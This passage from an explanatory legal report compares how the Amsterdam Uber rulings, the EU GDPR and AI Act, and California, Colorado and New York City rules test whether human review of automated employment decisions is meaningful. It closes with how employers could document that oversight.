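In April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber said its software flagged possible fraud and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Company protocols required them to examine other facts besides the software's information.

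The court held that software alone had decided three of the four cases, even though the process nominally included human review. Uber hadn't explained how its employees influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. The court found human intervention sufficiently plausible in the fourth case because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account.

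WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that Uber couldn't show that the team's work was much more than symbolic. The court found no examples or figures of the team speaking to drivers after a first warning and before deciding whether to close their accounts. The summary ends by stating that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, which contradicts this reasoning and the other accounts. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence, and that Uber faced €584,000 in penalties that October.

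The fourth driver's interview counted for more than Uber's written protocols because it was evidence about that particular decision. However, it shows only that somebody talked to the driver, not that the driver could have changed the outcome.

Because of the interview, that driver also lost a request for information about the algorithm's logic. The court held that the GDPR gives people a right to this information only when the decision is solely automated. It granted the requests of the three drivers whom nobody had interviewed. The companies had to disclose the factors they considered and the general weight of each, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. Trade secrecy didn't justify withholding everything.

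Metikoš thinks this reading of the GDPR is too narrow, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Austria's data protection authority took the broader view in 2020. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly fills the gap by giving people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in decisions based on high-risk systems, even when a person made them.

When workers take instructions from software, there may be no human review at all. In 2026, the foundation WIE International brought a collective claim against Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries. Its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* alleges that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without any human intervention, and that none of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. A company could hardly have a person consider every ride, so a dispute like this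 is likely to depend on the exceptions rather than the quality of human review.

### The AI Act's duty to oversee

The AI Act instead classes most software for hiring, promotion, dismissal and the evaluation of workers as high-risk, and an employer can't avoid the Act's duties by having a manager make the final decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes Article 14 of the Act as requiring people to oversee such systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't remove.

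Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the company that makes the system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

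Skitka's flight experiment showed that knowing about the bias is a weak safeguard against it, so an employer could tell every reviewer about it and still have reviewers who approve nearly everything.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for employment software on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to delay them until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says the amendment was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. Trade unions objected to a proposed change to a separate duty on staff training. Under the proposal, employers would have to "support the improvement" of their staff's AI skills instead of ensuring that those skills were sufficient, according to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*.

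Until December 2027, then, the GDPR remains the main EU-wide test of human involvement in decisions about staff.

### Three American tests

The United States has no equivalent of Article 22 that covers all employers. Some states and cities have written their own rules, which differ in how much influence software must have over a decision before they apply.

| | California privacy regulations | Colorado SB 26-189 | New York City Local Law 144 |
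|---|---|---|---|
| Software is covered if it | replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | materially influences a decision | substantially assists or replaces a discretionary decision |
| Effect of human involvement | Can take the software outside the rules | Workers can request a review after an adverse decision | Can take the software outside the law |
| Main duties | Risk assessment, notice, opt-out, access to information | Notice, human review, records for three years | Yearly bias audit, notice |
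| Status in December 2026 | In force; duties on automated decisions start by 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force since 2023 |

California's definition is the most detailed. Under its regulations, software substantially replaces a human decision if a business uses the output without human involvement (Faegre Drinker, *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, 2025). To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who reads only the score would fail the second condition.

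An employer whose reviewers meet all three conditions avoids the duties altogether, as Ogletree Deakins notes. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* objects that the rules no longer cover software that "facilitates" decisions, as an earlier draft did, and warns that companies may now claim human monitoring that exists in name only. The concern is reasonable because the employer is the first to judge whether its own reviewers qualify.

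Littler's *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking* says the rules cover hiring, pay, promotion and work assignments, but generally only at businesses with revenue above $26.6 million or large amounts of personal data. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *January 1, 2026 Effective Date*. California's separate civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, also cover software that only facilitates a human decision, so an employer with a qualified reviewer is still subject to discrimination law.

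Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026. It replaces the state's earlier AI law, which had not yet taken effect (Seyfarth, *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law*, 2026). The new law covers software that helps people decide as well as software that decides for them. According to Argento, Gordon and Wang's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*, it applies when the software's output materially influences a major employment decision. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so workers can't sue under it.

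In Colorado, workers can request human review after a decision goes against them, but employers can't use human review to avoid the rules. CFO Dive reports that the law provides for "meaningful human review and reconsideration" and that the attorney general must issue regulations by the time it takes effect. The value of this review will depend largely on what "meaningful" requires, because a second manager who sees the same software's recommendation before reconsidering the case may repeat the first manager's mistake.

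Colorado's law also exempts some AI tools that can shape a decision before a person makes it. *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (Law and the Workplace, 2026) reports that the law excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, draft or present information for human review. CFO Dive adds that the exemption doesn't apply if the tool also produces a score, ranking or recommendation that materially influences the decision. A tool that summarises the account executive's year but leaves out a client he won in March would therefore seem to be exempt, although the omission could lose him the promotion.

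New York City's law covers hiring and promotion. Under the city's 2023 rules, software substantially assists or replaces a decision when the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion based on other factors. A weight on paper can be misleading, however. If an AI score counts for 30% of the total, an interview for 40% and references for 30%, the AI score may still affect the result more than its weight suggests.

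| | AI score | Interview | References | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 90 | 70 | 80 | 79 |
| Candidate B | 50 | 80 | 80 | 71 |

The interview has the most weight and favours B, but A wins because their AI scores differ by 40 points and their interview scores by only 10. The employer could say that the AI score counted for less than the interview. The city might reply that the AI score overruled everything else, but it would need to see the separate scores to know.

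State lawmakers are moving away from requiring bias audits and towards requiring employers to tell people they use AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026). In May 2026, a Connecticut disclosure bill was awaiting the governor's signature, and Illinois had just proposed rules for its notice law. A worker who receives a notice learns that software was involved, but not whether the manager did anything besides agree with it.

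### What an employer could show

The European guidelines and California's regulations both call for a reviewer who is competent to judge the output and has the authority to change the result. California also requires the reviewer to consider other information. The courts in the SCHUFA and Uber cases looked at what happened in practice, such as how often low scores led to refusals and whether anyone had heard the driver's side. None of these tests sets a minimum review time, but a recruiter with one minute per résumé can't analyse much.

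A manager's account of her role is weak evidence of human review, since the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed felt in control even when they barely checked the AI's choices. Authority and information aren't enough to ensure it either, because participants in the University of Washington study had both and still mostly followed the biased AI.

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting oversight and fill it in for an imagined employer. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. An AI transcribes the answers and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%, and a hiring manager decides whom to invite. The AI is known to make transcription errors when the audio is poor, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their ratings.

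The template assigns oversight to three groups. Hiring managers get warnings about audio quality and the word error rate, the share of words the software transcribes wrongly. If a rating looks unreliable, they ignore it and assess the applicant themselves. Technicians watch for shifts in the ratings of different groups of applicants, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness. Technicians and compliance officers can each stop the rating system. Filling in the template revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

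This record would help an employer with some parts of the legal tests more than others.

| What the tests look for | What the hiring example documents | What would be stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The manager may ignore the rating | Cases in which she did so and her decision stood |
| Competence | Training in assessing applicants and interpreting ratings | Her results on practice cases with known errors |
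| Information | Warnings about audio and transcription | Which recordings she opened before deciding |
| Time | Only a warning that time may be short | Minutes spent and number of applicants that day |
| A real chance of a different outcome | An instruction to assess the applicant independently | Her own rating before she saw the AI's, and her reasons for the final decision |

The example also leaves the manager to judge how many transcription errors are too many, and the only records it describes are the reports the groups send each other. A manager who checked a rating carefully and found nothing wrong would leave the same record as one who never checked it.

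The measures that researchers use could supply much of what is missing. The ratings a manager makes before seeing the AI's would show how often it changed her mind, and practice cases would show how well she catches its errors. Suppose the employer gives her 20 practice cases in which the AI's rating is wrong and 20 in which it is right. If she rejects 12 of the wrong ratings and three of the right ones, she catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 15% of the good ratings. That 45-point gap is good evidence that she can tell right ratings from wrong ones. But with only 20 wrong ratings, her true rate of catching errors could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%, so it would be better to pool results from several managers.

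The Amsterdam court considered what Uber had done about each driver. An employer whose reviewers do well on average in practice cases could therefore still lose a case about an applicant whose recording nobody opened, so the employer also needs a record of each decision.

The tests also don't require much accuracy. A reviewer can meet all three of California's conditions and still miss half the software's mistakes. An employer that measures the reviewer's performance may therefore collect evidence against itself that the regulations don't require, which gives it a reason not to measure. Gaube and colleagues note that regulators would also struggle to test whether oversight works, because the legal criteria are hard to measure.

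They also warn that companies can scapegoat the people who oversee AI. A log of only the manager's name and decision makes this easy, since it shows that she approved a bad rating but not that she had 80 other applicants to assess that afternoon.
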